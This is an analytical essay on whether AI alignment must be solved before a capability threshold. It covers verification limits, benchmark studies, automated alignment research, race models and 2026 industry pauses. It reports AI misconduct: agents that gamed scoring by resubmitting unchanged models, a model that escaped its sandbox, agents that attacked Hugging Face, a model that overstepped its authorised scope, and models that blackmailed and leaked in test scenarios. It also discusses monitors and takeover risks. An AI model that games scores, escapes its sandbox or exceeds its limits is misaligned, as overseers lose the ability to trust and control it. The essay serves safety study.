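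Carlsmith's definition has a different weakness, which is that it does not count people voluntarily handing power to AIs as a loss of control. Großmann suggests that widespread use of AI may make people more willing to accept AIs acting for themselves. An AI could then gain power by changing what people are willing to give it, and whether alignment had failed would depend on whether the AI had persuaded or manipulated them. Carlsmith acknowledges that persuasion and manipulation can be hard to tell apart.

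**General guarantees of alignment face computational limits.** Großmann cites a 2026 proof by Ayushi Agarwal that checking whether a system has some alignment property for every possible input is *NP-hard* for simple neural networks and *undecidable* for architectures that can run any program. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as a large class of problems for which nobody knows a method that is always fast. A problem is undecidable if no procedure can answer it correctly in every case. Großmann also cites a proof that no general monitor, watching a sufficiently expressive system as it runs, can decide whether its next action will cause harm. Training cannot provide the missing guarantees, because developers have to reward a measurable substitute for what they want. In one experiment he describes, optimising the substitute harder improved performance on the real objective at first, then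 reduced it.

Großmann acknowledges that the computational results concern the worst case. No procedure can tell for every computer program whether it will eventually stop, but a programmer can easily prove that a particular program prints one line and stops. Engineers could in principle build only systems they know how to check. Real computers also have finite memory, so strict undecidability does not apply to them, though an exhaustive check could still take longer than the age of the universe. None of this gives developers a way to make a checkable system as capable as today's trained models. Großmann discusses one research programme that would try to do this by combining a verifier with a safety specification and a model of the world, but he argues that its guarantees would be only as good as the specification and the model.

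The survival standard does not require a guarantee, so these results do not rule out meeting it. Großmann's point about rare failures is a more serious problem for it. Suppose an AI makes a million decisions, each with the same independent chance of causing a catastrophe. To keep the total risk below 50%, the chance per decision must be less than ln 2 / 1,000,000, or about seven in ten million. Even Yudkowsky's standard, which sounds lax, would then require extraordinary reliability. This calculation overstates the difficulty if the danger comes mainly from a system's goals, because failures would then tend to occur together, and an AI with safe goals could make all million decisions without a catastrophe.

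**A system made of aligned parts may still be unsafe.** Großmann describes an experiment with models trained to follow the written principles that Anthropic gives its AI, Claude. Organisations of several such agents achieved business goals more effectively than single agents, but followed the principles less well. A simpler case is software that predicts where crime will occur. Police sent to an area record more crime there, which leads the software to send more police. Großmann concedes that none of the multi-agent experiments he cites showed that the individual agents were perfectly aligned to begin with. Mowshowitz reached a similar conclusion from economics in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, arguing that even if people solved alignment, competition would push them to give AIs more and more authority.

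This claim shows that solving alignment might not be enough, not that alignment is unsolvable. A supporter of the deadline argument can accept that, since the argument requires only that alignment come first. Großmann anticipates the reply that alignment is meant to prevent catastrophes, not every bad effect of AI, and answers that nobody can identify all the catastrophes in advance in a complex society. That is a good reason to invest in other protections as well, but preventing a catastrophe that people have already identified is still just as useful.

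### A line to cross more than once

The weaker standards therefore survive Großmann's objections, but a developer who meets one of them with one system may have to meet it again with the next. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives a small example, in which a model trained for long tasks failed during limited internal use in ways the company's existing tests had missed. OpenAI suspended access, wrote new tests, improved the model's alignment and monitoring, and then restored limited access. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reports that in August the company kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it used smaller runs to gather more evidence of alignment.

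OpenAI's leaders have since proposed making this routine. According to the Greek technology outlet InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want companies to demonstrate adequate safeguards each time their models are about to pass a set level of capability. They favour defining the levels using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, together with other evaluations. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses the gains models make by reasoning step by step. Developers could therefore pass a level without knowing it.

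Whether repeated success is realistic depends on how the risk changes from one generation to the next. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each new generation has a 2% chance of failing beyond repair. The chance that 20 generations all succeed is 0.98^20, or about 67%, and if the generations never stop, failure becomes almost certain. If instead each aligned generation helps align the next, so that the risk halves every time, the risks are 2%, 1%, 0.5% and so on, and the total stays below 4% however many generations follow. Carlsmith's plan to rely on AI help depends on something like the second pattern, in which the help improves faster than the problem gets harder.

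People could also end the sequence by not building anything stronger. Altman and Brockman propose a limit on how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities, partly because they think even a fully aligned system could escape human control if people could no longer understand it. They would let the limit rise as confidence in safety techniques grows, and each increase would require developers to show again that their systems were safe.

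## Can alignment be solved before, and apart from, building capable AI?

A developer who must show that each new generation of AI is safe before building it needs to do most of the research on earlier generations. The deadline argument makes the same demand of humanity, which has to finish the research before any system passes the threshold. This is the premise of separability, and it combines three claims:

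- **Distinctness.** Alignment is a different problem from making AI more capable, so progress on capability will not solve it automatically.
- **Early completion.** Researchers can finish the work before anyone builds a dangerous system.
- **No acceleration.** Work on alignment does not bring the threshold closer.

If alignment is not a separate problem from capability, ordinary AI progress might solve it, and nobody would need to rush. If alignment cannot be solved by the time capable AI is expected, people will miss the deadline however hard they try, unless they postpone it. If alignment work speeds up capability, it can still be worth doing, but only when its benefits outweigh the harm of having less time.

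### Is alignment a distinct problem?

The main theoretical argument that alignment is distinct from capability is Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal. For example, a programmer can reverse the sign of a chess program's scoring rule, and the program will search just as skilfully for ways to lose. But the thesis is only that such combinations are possible, so it doesn't establish whether the methods developers actually use tend to produce capable systems with bad goals.

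Supporters of alignment research distinguish what an AI can do from how easily people can direct it. Opponents reply that people prefer intelligent assistants, so training an AI to satisfy their preferences largely means making it more intelligent. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) distrusted such arguments on either side and proposed to settle these disputes by measurement.

The researchers collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics, medical questions and common sense. They used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of scores on which the models differed most. This combination accounted for about 71% of the variation, and they used it as each model's capability score. They then checked whether safety benchmarks ranked the models in the same order as the capability score. A correlation of 100% means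 an identical order, and −100% means the reverse. Pairs of capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5%, and the researchers counted anything below 40% as low.

| What a higher score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Recognises everyday moral considerations | 82% |
| Avoids repeating common misconceptions | 81% |
| Gives better answers in conversation | 79% |
| Treats demographic groups alike in decisions | 33% |
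| Resists human-written jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into harmful compliance) | −31% |
| Avoids repeating the user's preferred answer | −67% |
| Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −88% |

Ren and colleagues concluded that scores on around half of the safety benchmarks they examined closely tracked general capability. A company could raise those scores by training a bigger model and present the result as progress on safety, which the researchers call "safetywashing".

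The negative correlations matter more for the deadline argument, because they show problems that got worse as models improved. On ethics, more capable models were better at recognising moral considerations but behaved worse in text adventure games that tempt players to seek power and break rules, where the correlation was −50%. This would make sense if knowing what people value were different from acting on it. The researchers suggested this distinction, but warned against relying on it for new benchmarks without measuring.

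Two later studies complicate the result. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Rankings on tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with rankings on capability tests than with one another, although the correlation with capability was negative for privacy and unsafe behaviour. One reason is that some tests do not measure what their names suggest. In a widely used bias test, a model reads that Maria and John often go to the gym together and has to answer who is strong. The correct answer is that there is not enough information to tell. A model might answer "John" because it is biased or because it reasons poorly. Desai and colleagues also found that whether an AI model graded the answers was a better predictor of which benchmarks would agree than the concept they were supposed to measure.

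Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, studied models acting as agents. Models with higher scores on tests of knowledge were better at completing customer service tasks, with a correlation of 0.60. But they were somewhat worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, with a correlation of −0.44 across 21 models. The second correlation shrank to −0.16 in a larger sample of 40, so it may not reflect a general pattern. The study found stronger evidence that models with similar knowledge scores differed in safety depending on who made them. After adjusting for those scores, the developer accounted for roughly a third of the variation in blackmail and leaking, and more than half of the variation in resistance to jailbreaks. Wang and colleagues call their analysis exploratory and do not claim that the developers' choices caused the differences. Still,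 the finding is consistent with *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on AI agents, which reports that training aimed specifically at safety reduced vulnerability substantially more than greater general capability would predict.

Alignment therefore seems distinct from capability in much of how models behave, though many popular benchmarks are poor evidence of this. None of these tests shows how a model would behave if it could defeat attempts to correct it, which is the behaviour the deadline argument is about.

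### Can researchers finish before the dangerous systems exist?

MIRI's best-known defence of early theoretical work is Yudkowsky's 2018 dialogue "The Rocket Alignment Problem". It is set in a world where people want to fly to the Moon but have not discovered the laws of motion. Most of them assume that engineers will work out the steering once they have powerful rockets. A small institute instead studies a simplified problem, how fast a cannonball would have to travel to circle a perfectly round Earth with no atmosphere. Its researchers reason that people who could not aim a rocket even in this idealised world do not yet understand the problem, and that more powerful engines would not help them understand it.

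The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Paul Christiano, took a similar approach in its 2021 report on "eliciting latent knowledge". The report describes an AI guarding a diamond in a vault. A thief might take the diamond and leave a picture of it in front of the camera. The AI might know this, while the people watching the screen would not. The report looks for a way to train the AI to tell them what it knows. This is difficult because the training could equally well produce an AI that says whatever a person watching the screen would believe. One researcher proposes a training method, and another describes a situation in which it would fail. They can do this without any AI. So far nobody has found a method that survives every such counterexample.

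More than two centuries before anyone launched a satellite, Newton described how a cannonball fired fast enough would orbit the Earth, so theory can come long before engineering. But he could check his laws against the Moon and planets, which were already in orbit, while alignment theorists have no superintelligences to observe. Rocket engineers had Newton's laws from the beginning and still lost many rockets while learning to build reliable ones.

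Alignment methods therefore need tests on real systems, and the most informative systems may arrive late. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), of the UK government's AI Security Institute, argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that researchers can currently test these methods reliably only on models weaker than humans. Such models are often easy to catch when misaligned, because they tend to state their intentions in their written reasoning or deceive people clumsily. A method that works on them may fail on a model that does neither. The paper adds that researchers cannot simply give a much stronger model the opportunity to do serious harm and see what happens.

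Suppose that alignment takes 12 years of serial research, so hiring more people does not shorten the total. The first eight years consist of theory and experiments on weak models, and the last four require systems that appear only two years before the threshold.

| When research starts | When the early work ends | When all the work ends |
|---|---|---|
| 6 years before the threshold | 2 years after it | 6 years after it |
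| 8 years before | at the threshold | 4 years after it |
| 10 years before | 2 years before it | 2 years after it |
| 20 years before | 12 years before it | 2 years after it |

Starting ten years before the threshold instead of six means finishing four years earlier, but starting even sooner gains nothing. Researchers who began 20 years before the threshold would have to wait a decade for the systems they needed, and would still finish two years late. More generally, if the late work takes L years and the necessary systems appear G years before the threshold, the work will finish at least L − G years late, however early it starts.

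A delay can make up the two-year shortfall if it comes after the necessary systems appear. If people postpone the threshold by two years at that point, the researchers finish just in time. If they instead pause all AI development for two years before the systems appear, both the systems and the threshold arrive two years later, so the gap between them is unchanged and the researchers are still two years late. The early pause would help only if the researchers were behind on the first eight years of work.

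The numbers are invented, and the late work might take much less than four years. If theory turned out to be enough, no late work would be needed.

### Can AI do the last part of the work faster?

The other way to finish on time is to speed up the alignment work that can't be done until capable AI systems exist. Those systems might be able to do much of that work themselves, which was the hope behind OpenAI's Superalignment team. Anthropic tried this on a small scale by giving nine copies of its Claude Opus 4.6 model a shared forum and asking them to improve on methods for supervising a strong model with a weaker one.

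A larger study followed in August 2026. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave AI agents ten problems to work on:

- agreeing with a user's false beliefs;
- complying with jailbreaks;
- obeying instructions hidden in documents or tool output;
- seeking power;
- deception;
- making claims that a source does not support;
- social bias;
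- violating privacy;
- "reward hacking", or exploiting a measurable substitute for the real goal;
- hiding uncertainty.

Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each problem in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of the literature, proposed a training method, wrote it up and had another AI check the code. It then trained a small open model for about 30 minutes and sent it to a separate program for scoring. The agents could read and build on one another's results. They were not allowed to copy the behaviour of a stronger model, train on the benchmarks, or use a method that significantly damaged the model's general abilities.

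The researchers measured how much of the gap to a perfect score each method closed, so improving from 60% to 90% on a benchmark would count as closing three quarters of the gap. They combined three to five benchmarks so that failing to improve on any one reduced the total to zero. According to Anthropic, the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the problem. These methods also improved scores on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and they worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. This is better evidence that alignment is distinct from capability than a correlation between benchmarks would be, because the agents changed the models' behaviour while largely preserving their general abilities.

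For comparison, 28 human researchers with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety contributed 30 ideas for seven of the ten problems. Each had up to eight hours to develop a method. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven problems, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to do so. Giving the agents a human idea to start from did not improve their results.

The contest favored the agents, which tried about 150 methods per problem and learned from the results, while the human researchers each submitted an idea without seeing how it performed. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the best of so many noisy scores exaggerates the agents' success, and they do not treat the contest as a direct comparison. In a widely visible figure on deception, Anthropic reports that Claude closed 85% of the gap and humans closed 20%, but the human number is an average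 over six ideas. Claude's best method did only 20% better than the best human proposal.

A second experiment came closer to what the plan would eventually require, which is for a weaker AI to align a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 and tested more than 50 approaches. The best one closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released after its full alignment training. But the early version had already received some alignment-related training, and it was only slightly more capable than Sonnet 5, scoring 158 on a general capability index to Sonnet 5's 156. The experiment also covered only the ten problems the researchers had chosen.

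In all these experiments, people had already identified the problem and worked out how to score it. The late work in the example may consist mostly of problems where nobody has done that. Chen and colleagues point out that an agent without a benchmark has nothing to improve, and that some failures may appear only after a model has been working for days, which makes each experiment slow. They worry that alignment "may improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to obtain". Their agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, usually by resubmitting an unchanged model in case it scored higher by chance. None of the methods the study reports came from these 39 attempts, but the agents did not try very hard to avoid detection.

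Bowkis and colleagues think automated alignment research could fail even if the AI doing it is not trying to sabotage it. Alignment research involves many judgements that people are bad at checking, such as how much a test on a weak model reveals about a strong one. An AI trained to produce work that reviewers approve of will tend to make the mistakes that reviewers miss. Its studies may also share hidden assumptions, so ten of them may provide little more evidence than one.

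Suppose a system is equally likely to be safe or unsafe before anyone studies it. Ten papers then report results that are each twice as likely if the system is safe. If the papers are independent, the odds that it is safe rise to 2^10, or 1,024, to 1. If all ten depend on the same untested assumption and the last nine add no evidence to the first, the odds are only 2 to 1, which leaves a one-in-three chance that the system is unsafe. A team that wrongly treated the papers as independent would go ahead with great confidence despite that risk.

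AI labour can also shorten the time available, because the same systems can speed up capability research. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) lists such self-reinforcing progress among four possible routes from human-level AI to superintelligence. In the example, suppose AI makes the four years of late alignment work go *a* times as fast and the last two years of capability work *c* times as fast. The alignment work finishes in time only if 4/*a* is no more than 2/*c*, so *a* must be at least twice *c*. If AI doubles the speed of both, the alignment work takes two years, but the capability work is finished after one.

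Work that people cannot hand over to AI makes this harder. If two of the four late years consist of judgements that only humans can safely make, two years of work remain even if AI does everything else instantly. That work would just finish before the deadline if capability research goes no faster than before, and would miss it if capability research speeds up at all. AI could still help finish the late work in time, but it would have to speed up alignment research much more than capability research, and the August study did not compare the two.

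### Does alignment work bring the threshold closer?

The best-known example of alignment work that made AI more useful is reinforcement learning from human feedback. In a 2017 paper, Christiano and colleagues from OpenAI and DeepMind had people repeatedly choose the better of two short clips of an AI's behaviour. They trained a second model to predict these choices, then used its predictions to reward the AI. They intended the method to convey goals that people can recognise but cannot write down. With about 900 comparisons, they taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, which would have been hard to specify in code.

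OpenAI later applied it to language models. In the company's 2022 InstructGPT paper, people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. Later that year OpenAI released ChatGPT, which it had trained by a similar method to follow instructions rather than just continue text. Alignment research had thus helped create a product whose success drew a great deal of money and attention to AI.

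How much this moved the threshold is less clear. Other developers had strong commercial reasons to make models follow instructions, so they might have invented something similar soon afterwards. In 2023 Christiano defended the research partly by arguing that holding it back would have hidden what models could already do and made later progress more abrupt. But after ChatGPT, it is hard to maintain that alignment work never accelerates capability.

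The effect depends on the kind of work. A proof about an idealised agent gives a company little to sell, while a better way to train a model on human preferences is useful immediately. Ren and colleagues note that alignment in practice often means "business alignment", or getting models to complete code, summarise documents and edit text as customers want. The August study of automated researchers does not settle the question, because it rejected methods that made models less capable but not methods that made them more capable. The study's software is also public, and people could in principle use the same cycle of proposing, training and scoring to raise a model's capabilities.

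### Do developers need alignment to win the race?

Some people regard this overlap as good news because it gives companies a selfish reason to work on alignment. Aschenbrenner, who co-wrote the Superalignment team's first major paper in 2023, made this case the same year in *Want to win the AGI race?* He argued that society would not let a company deploy a system that many experts thought had a 10% chance of destroying humanity. As AI became more powerful, the public, employees, boards and the national security establishment would all demand assurance. He cited the coronavirus pandemic, when Americans went from apparent indifference to lockdowns within weeks. He thought the response to AI might be just as clumsy but would probably be strong enough to block deployment. He concluded that even a developer who cared only about beating China should invest in alignment.

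Aschenbrenner did not think this would happen automatically. He expected developers' existing plans to leave the safety of their systems ambiguous until very late, and argued that "probably not" would be an unacceptable answer to whether a superhuman system would go haywire. He thought a convincing solution would be enormously valuable commercially even if society blocked unsafe systems in only half of all plausible futures. In a footnote, he wondered whether companies would then keep their alignment methods secret, which would be bad for everyone if a less careful rival reached the threshold first.

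If society blocked every unsafe system, the deadline would mostly disappear, because developers couldn't take the dangerous step until alignment was solved. But alignment work would then speed up the deployment of powerful AI by removing the last obstacle. Anyone who uses this argument to persuade companies to fund alignment cannot also claim that the work doesn't affect the pace of AI.

Events since 2023 give the argument some support. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the planned public release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. But OpenAI already sells very capable models while acknowledging that it cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm. Developers evidently need some alignment to have a product, but much less than the deadline argument requires.

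Aschenbrenner himself calls aligning superhuman systems "a much harder problem than near-term alignment", because people cannot reliably supervise a model whose work they do not understand. Customers can reward a company for fixing the failures they notice, such as ignoring instructions or inventing facts. But a system waiting for a chance to escape control might serve them as well as one with safe goals.

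Blocking deployment may also come too late. A company has to build and test a system before it can ask permission to sell it, and a system past the threshold could do irreversible damage while still in the laboratory. The commercial incentive might still work if investors and regulators demanded evidence of alignment before training began. Even then, a company would profit from evidence that convinced them, whether or not it was correct.

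## Is the date fixed, or do people set it?

Some of the schedules in the previous section miss the deadline by a year or two, and would meet it if people could postpone the threshold that long. The deadline argument assumes that they can't, because it treats the date as exogenous. But even if one researcher has to take the date as given, it may be *endogenous* for a group of developers or governments, meaning that their choices move it, by an amount that depends on who is trying.

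### How far each party could move it

In a hypothetical case, the leading American developer would reach the capability threshold in 24 months, its closest American rival in 27 and the best Chinese developer in 33. The gaps between these dates are in line with an estimate by Anthropic's Dario Amodei. According to *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026), he thinks the gap between American developers is usually a few months at most, and their lead over China seldom exceeds six to twelve months. The dates may change if different parties stop work for a year while everyone else carries on.

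| Who stops for a year | When somebody first reaches the threshold | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| One researcher at the leading developer | about month 24 | almost none |
| The second American developer | month 24 | none |
| The leading developer | month 27 | 3 months |
| Both American developers | month 33 | 9 months |
| All three developers | month 36 | 12 months |

A group can delay the threshold by at most its lead over the next developer that continues. If the leader stopped forever, the threshold would still arrive in month 27. A government that can bind all its own companies has more influence, and it may gain further time by slowing foreign rivals, for example with export controls on chips. All the developers, or the governments that regulate them, would have to act together to choose the date freely.

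These figures don't account for how developers affect one another. Rivals that learn from the leader's models might slow down without them, or they might hurry to take the lead. Mowshowitz thinks the American lead over China is larger than Amodei believes, especially when judged by whether Chinese developers would push the frontier much further on their own.

### The argument that somebody will build it anyway

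In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom proposed a "technological completion conjecture": unless scientific and technological work effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. If that is right, when one group refuses to build a dangerous technology, another will eventually build it.

The conjecture is about whether people will obtain a capability, and it would be equally true if they obtained it in 2030 or in 2300. In the same chapter, Bostrom recommended slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, which would be pointless if nobody could change the order in which they arrive. Anyone who infers a fixed date from the conjecture must also explain why nobody with the power to slow development would use it.

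In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) offer such an explanation with a simple model. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

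A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The maximum capability *μ* also matters, because cutting safety does little to improve a team's chances when differences in ability are large.

If two teams have *e* = 1 and *μ* = 1, neither knows how capable either team is, and both choose the same level of safety *s*, each wins half the time. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*. Winning is worth *s* to the team, since its AI works with that probability, so its expected payoff rises by *sε*. But in the half of cases that it would have won anyway, the cut adds *ε* to the risk of disaster, which lowers its expected payoff by *ε*/2. A team therefore gains by cutting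 safety as long as *s* is above 1/2. Both teams settle at *s* = 1/2, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With *n* teams the formula is *s* = *μ*/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1.

The teams are less careful when they know their own capability. If each team knows only its own, it sets its safety at half that capability. The more capable team always wins, and the higher of two random draws between 0 and 1 averages 2/3, so the winner's safety averages 1/3 and the chance of disaster rises to 67%. If the teams also know each other's capability, the leader's safety is limited to the size of its lead, which averages 1/3, so the chance of disaster is again 67%.

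The formulas give these results for other cases:

| Case | Teams know nothing | Each knows its own capability | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *μ* = 1, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, *μ* = 2, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, *μ* = 1, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, *μ* = 1, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

More teams usually mean more danger, except when each team knows only its own capability and *μ* is high. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is unlikely to beat four others. At *μ* = 10 and *e* = 1, going from two teams to five reduces the chance of disaster from 1.3% to 0.5%. Lower enmity always helps, and the paper suggests building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects. OpenAI makes a promise of this kind in its charter, which *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) quotes.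 If a safety-conscious project comes close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before OpenAI does, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start helping.

The model shows why a careful team might skimp on safety, but it is weak evidence that the date is fixed. It contains no dates, and no team has the option of staying out of the race. The pressure on each team comes entirely from what the other teams choose. In the first case above, each team's expected payoff is 0.25. If both promised complete safety and kept the promise, each would get 0.5, because an AI would certainly work and each team would have an even chance of building it. A team that secretly broke the promise could raise its own payoff only to about 0.54, while reducing its partner's to 0.33. That gain is small enough that a reasonable chance of getting caught might remove the temptation to cheat. Armstrong and his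 co-authors mention such agreements as a way out of the race.

### The argument that people can choose

Katja Grace argued for trying to slow AI down in "Let's think about slowing down AI" (2022). She found it strange that people who feared AI would destroy the world were willing to attempt extremely ambitious technical projects but dismissed slowing down as unrealistic. She pointed out that people have slowed or stopped many technologies with obvious value. Her examples include human cloning, the genetic modification of people, and vaccines against a common streptococcus, which American regulators kept out of human trials from the 1970s to the 2000s although the bacterium killed about half a million people a year. In the 1970s biologists also agreed to suspend some experiments with recombinant DNA until they had safety guidelines. Countries held back from cloning humans even though nothing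 like a world government forced them to.

These cases show that delays of decades are possible, though AI is harder to delay. A company that holds back on AI has competitors earning tens of billions of dollars from it, which was not true of human cloning. Grace also questioned whether AI is an arms race, since a country gains nothing by being first to build a machine it can't control.

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) develops that objection while granting much of what supporters of racing believe. They believe that AGI is feasible soon, that whoever controls it could dominate everyone else, that national security therefore depends on who controls it, and that some rival is racing or soon will be. The paper models the choice as a prisoner's dilemma. If neither side races, each gets a payoff of 3. If both race, each gets 2. If one races alone, it gets 4 and the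 other gets 0. Racing is better for each side whatever the other does, so both race and end up worse off than if neither had.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that these payoffs leave out most of the risks of racing. Besides the chance that AI takes control from people, they list misuse by whoever controls the AI, war to stop a rival from getting it, accumulating disruptions, and a gradual handover of power to machines. They also doubt that winning the race would bring complete domination.

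If these costs are large enough, they can change each side's best choice. Suppose, using invented numbers, that they reduce the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 2, and the payoff when both race from 2 to 1. Each side now does better to hold back if its rival does, for a payoff of 3 rather than 2, but still does better to race if its rival races. It should therefore hold back if it thinks its rival is less than 50% likely to race. The problem is now mistrust rather than temptation, and inspections and credible promises can reduce mistrust. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that racing may be justified against an opponent who is certain to race, but they think such certainty is implausible and that each side can influence the other. In 2025 they did not believe a race to AGI had begun.

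### Developers begin to ask for a slower pace

At the start of 2026 Anthropic treated the pace as something it could not control. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Mowshowitz reports that Amodei's January essay flatly said others would go ahead regardless. On 24 February Anthropic put a new version of its safety policy into effect. Semafor reported that month, in "Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development", that the company had dropped its promise to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. In the table of delays, a developer without a lead cannot move the date, so the new policy makes sense for a company that cares only about the date. But if every developer adopted the same policy and none was far ahead, none would pause.

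A conditional promise avoids part of this problem. The legal site Lawfare quotes a leading developer as expecting to "slow down or temporarily pause" if others at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. Two companies that made this promise could pause together if each could check on the other.

In late July, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It warns that AI development may accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the results, and that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately controlling the pace. Mowshowitz stresses in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the signatories were asking for the ability to slow down later, and that many may not have wanted to slow down yet. By one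 count he cites, they made up 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's AI staff. They included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, and Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter. The signatories could hardly affect the date individually, but together they got two of the leading developers to support the principle that somebody should be able to control it.

Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September and called for slower progress immediately. His reasons were that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, because it was helping to build its successors, and that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He proposed slowing progress rather than halting it, in three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the same access as an employee, which Anthropic promised to do on its own. Then companies in democratic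 countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, their governments would seek agreement with authoritarian ones.

Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because models then were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently, so studying them would have taught researchers little about alignment. He considers current models an excellent source of evidence, and believes that "an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical levels could greatly reduce the risk. His view is a reply to people who favour racing because they think alignment research needs more capable systems to study. If those systems already exist, a delay would not hold up the research.

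Amodei's rivals were receptive, but they did not all mean the same thing by slowing down. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, cites a Bloomberg report that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had discussed a coordinated voluntary pause with his staff. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Altman backed Amodei's proposal and promised to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk also endorsed it, but added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could keep new capabilities from the public, which would limit releases without postponing the threshold.

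*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) proposed a law with five elements: risk assessments, independent testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and limits on the frontier as a whole. Under the speed limit, the most specific of the five, a company that trained a significantly more capable model could not use it to improve future models for perhaps 60 to 90 days.

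Amodei still calls stopping or pausing altogether "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI has great benefits, and he believes developers can build it safely. Only the first depends on what others would do, so the other two would count against moving the date even if everyone could agree to move it. Mowshowitz wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included all the relevant parties. Amodei's answer would show how much of his opposition depends on China.

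### What the companies paused

OpenAI was the first to hold back much of its work. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reports that it paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox. Axios's "OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face" reported in August that the company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it planned to deploy. A broader pause followed in September, which OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* says came "at a real competitive cost". Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* reports that OpenAI also suspended a quarter of its production engineering projects during a security drive.

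In "Improving our alignment and security efforts", Anthropic announced in August that it had paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*, the company's later steps did not follow any particular incident.

| Company and time | What it held back | For how long |
|---|---|---|
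| OpenAI, August | reinforcement learning for models it planned to deploy | two weeks |
| OpenAI, September | training and evaluation of its most capable models | not announced |
| Anthropic, summer | riskier reinforcement learning environments | several weeks |
| Anthropic, from November | pretraining of its next model | at least six weeks, until January |
| Anthropic, from November | use of each new frontier model to improve later ones | 14 days after training |
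| Anthropic, autumn | general release of new frontier models | until its misuse safeguards improve |

OpenAI has not said how long the September pause lasted. On 1 December, Webtekno's *OpenAI, "Yapay Zekâyı Yavaşlatma" Çağrısında Anthropic'e Destek Verdi* reported that it was unclear whether the pause was still in force.

Outsiders cannot easily check Anthropic's delay either. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that nobody outside the company saw the original November start date or will see the day training begins. In October, before its shares went on sale, Anthropic had told investors about a delay of more than a month. The blogger accepts that something in the schedule probably changed, because false statements in a prospectus carry legal risk. But Anthropic released new versions of two major models on 9 November, so the delay did not stop it from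 selling improved products.

Still, these pauses suggest that companies can influence the date. Two close competitors postponed valuable work within a few months of each other, and neither had a binding promise that the other would do the same. OpenAI complains that it makes important safety decisions without knowing whether other companies follow comparable standards. Inspections might reduce this kind of mistrust.

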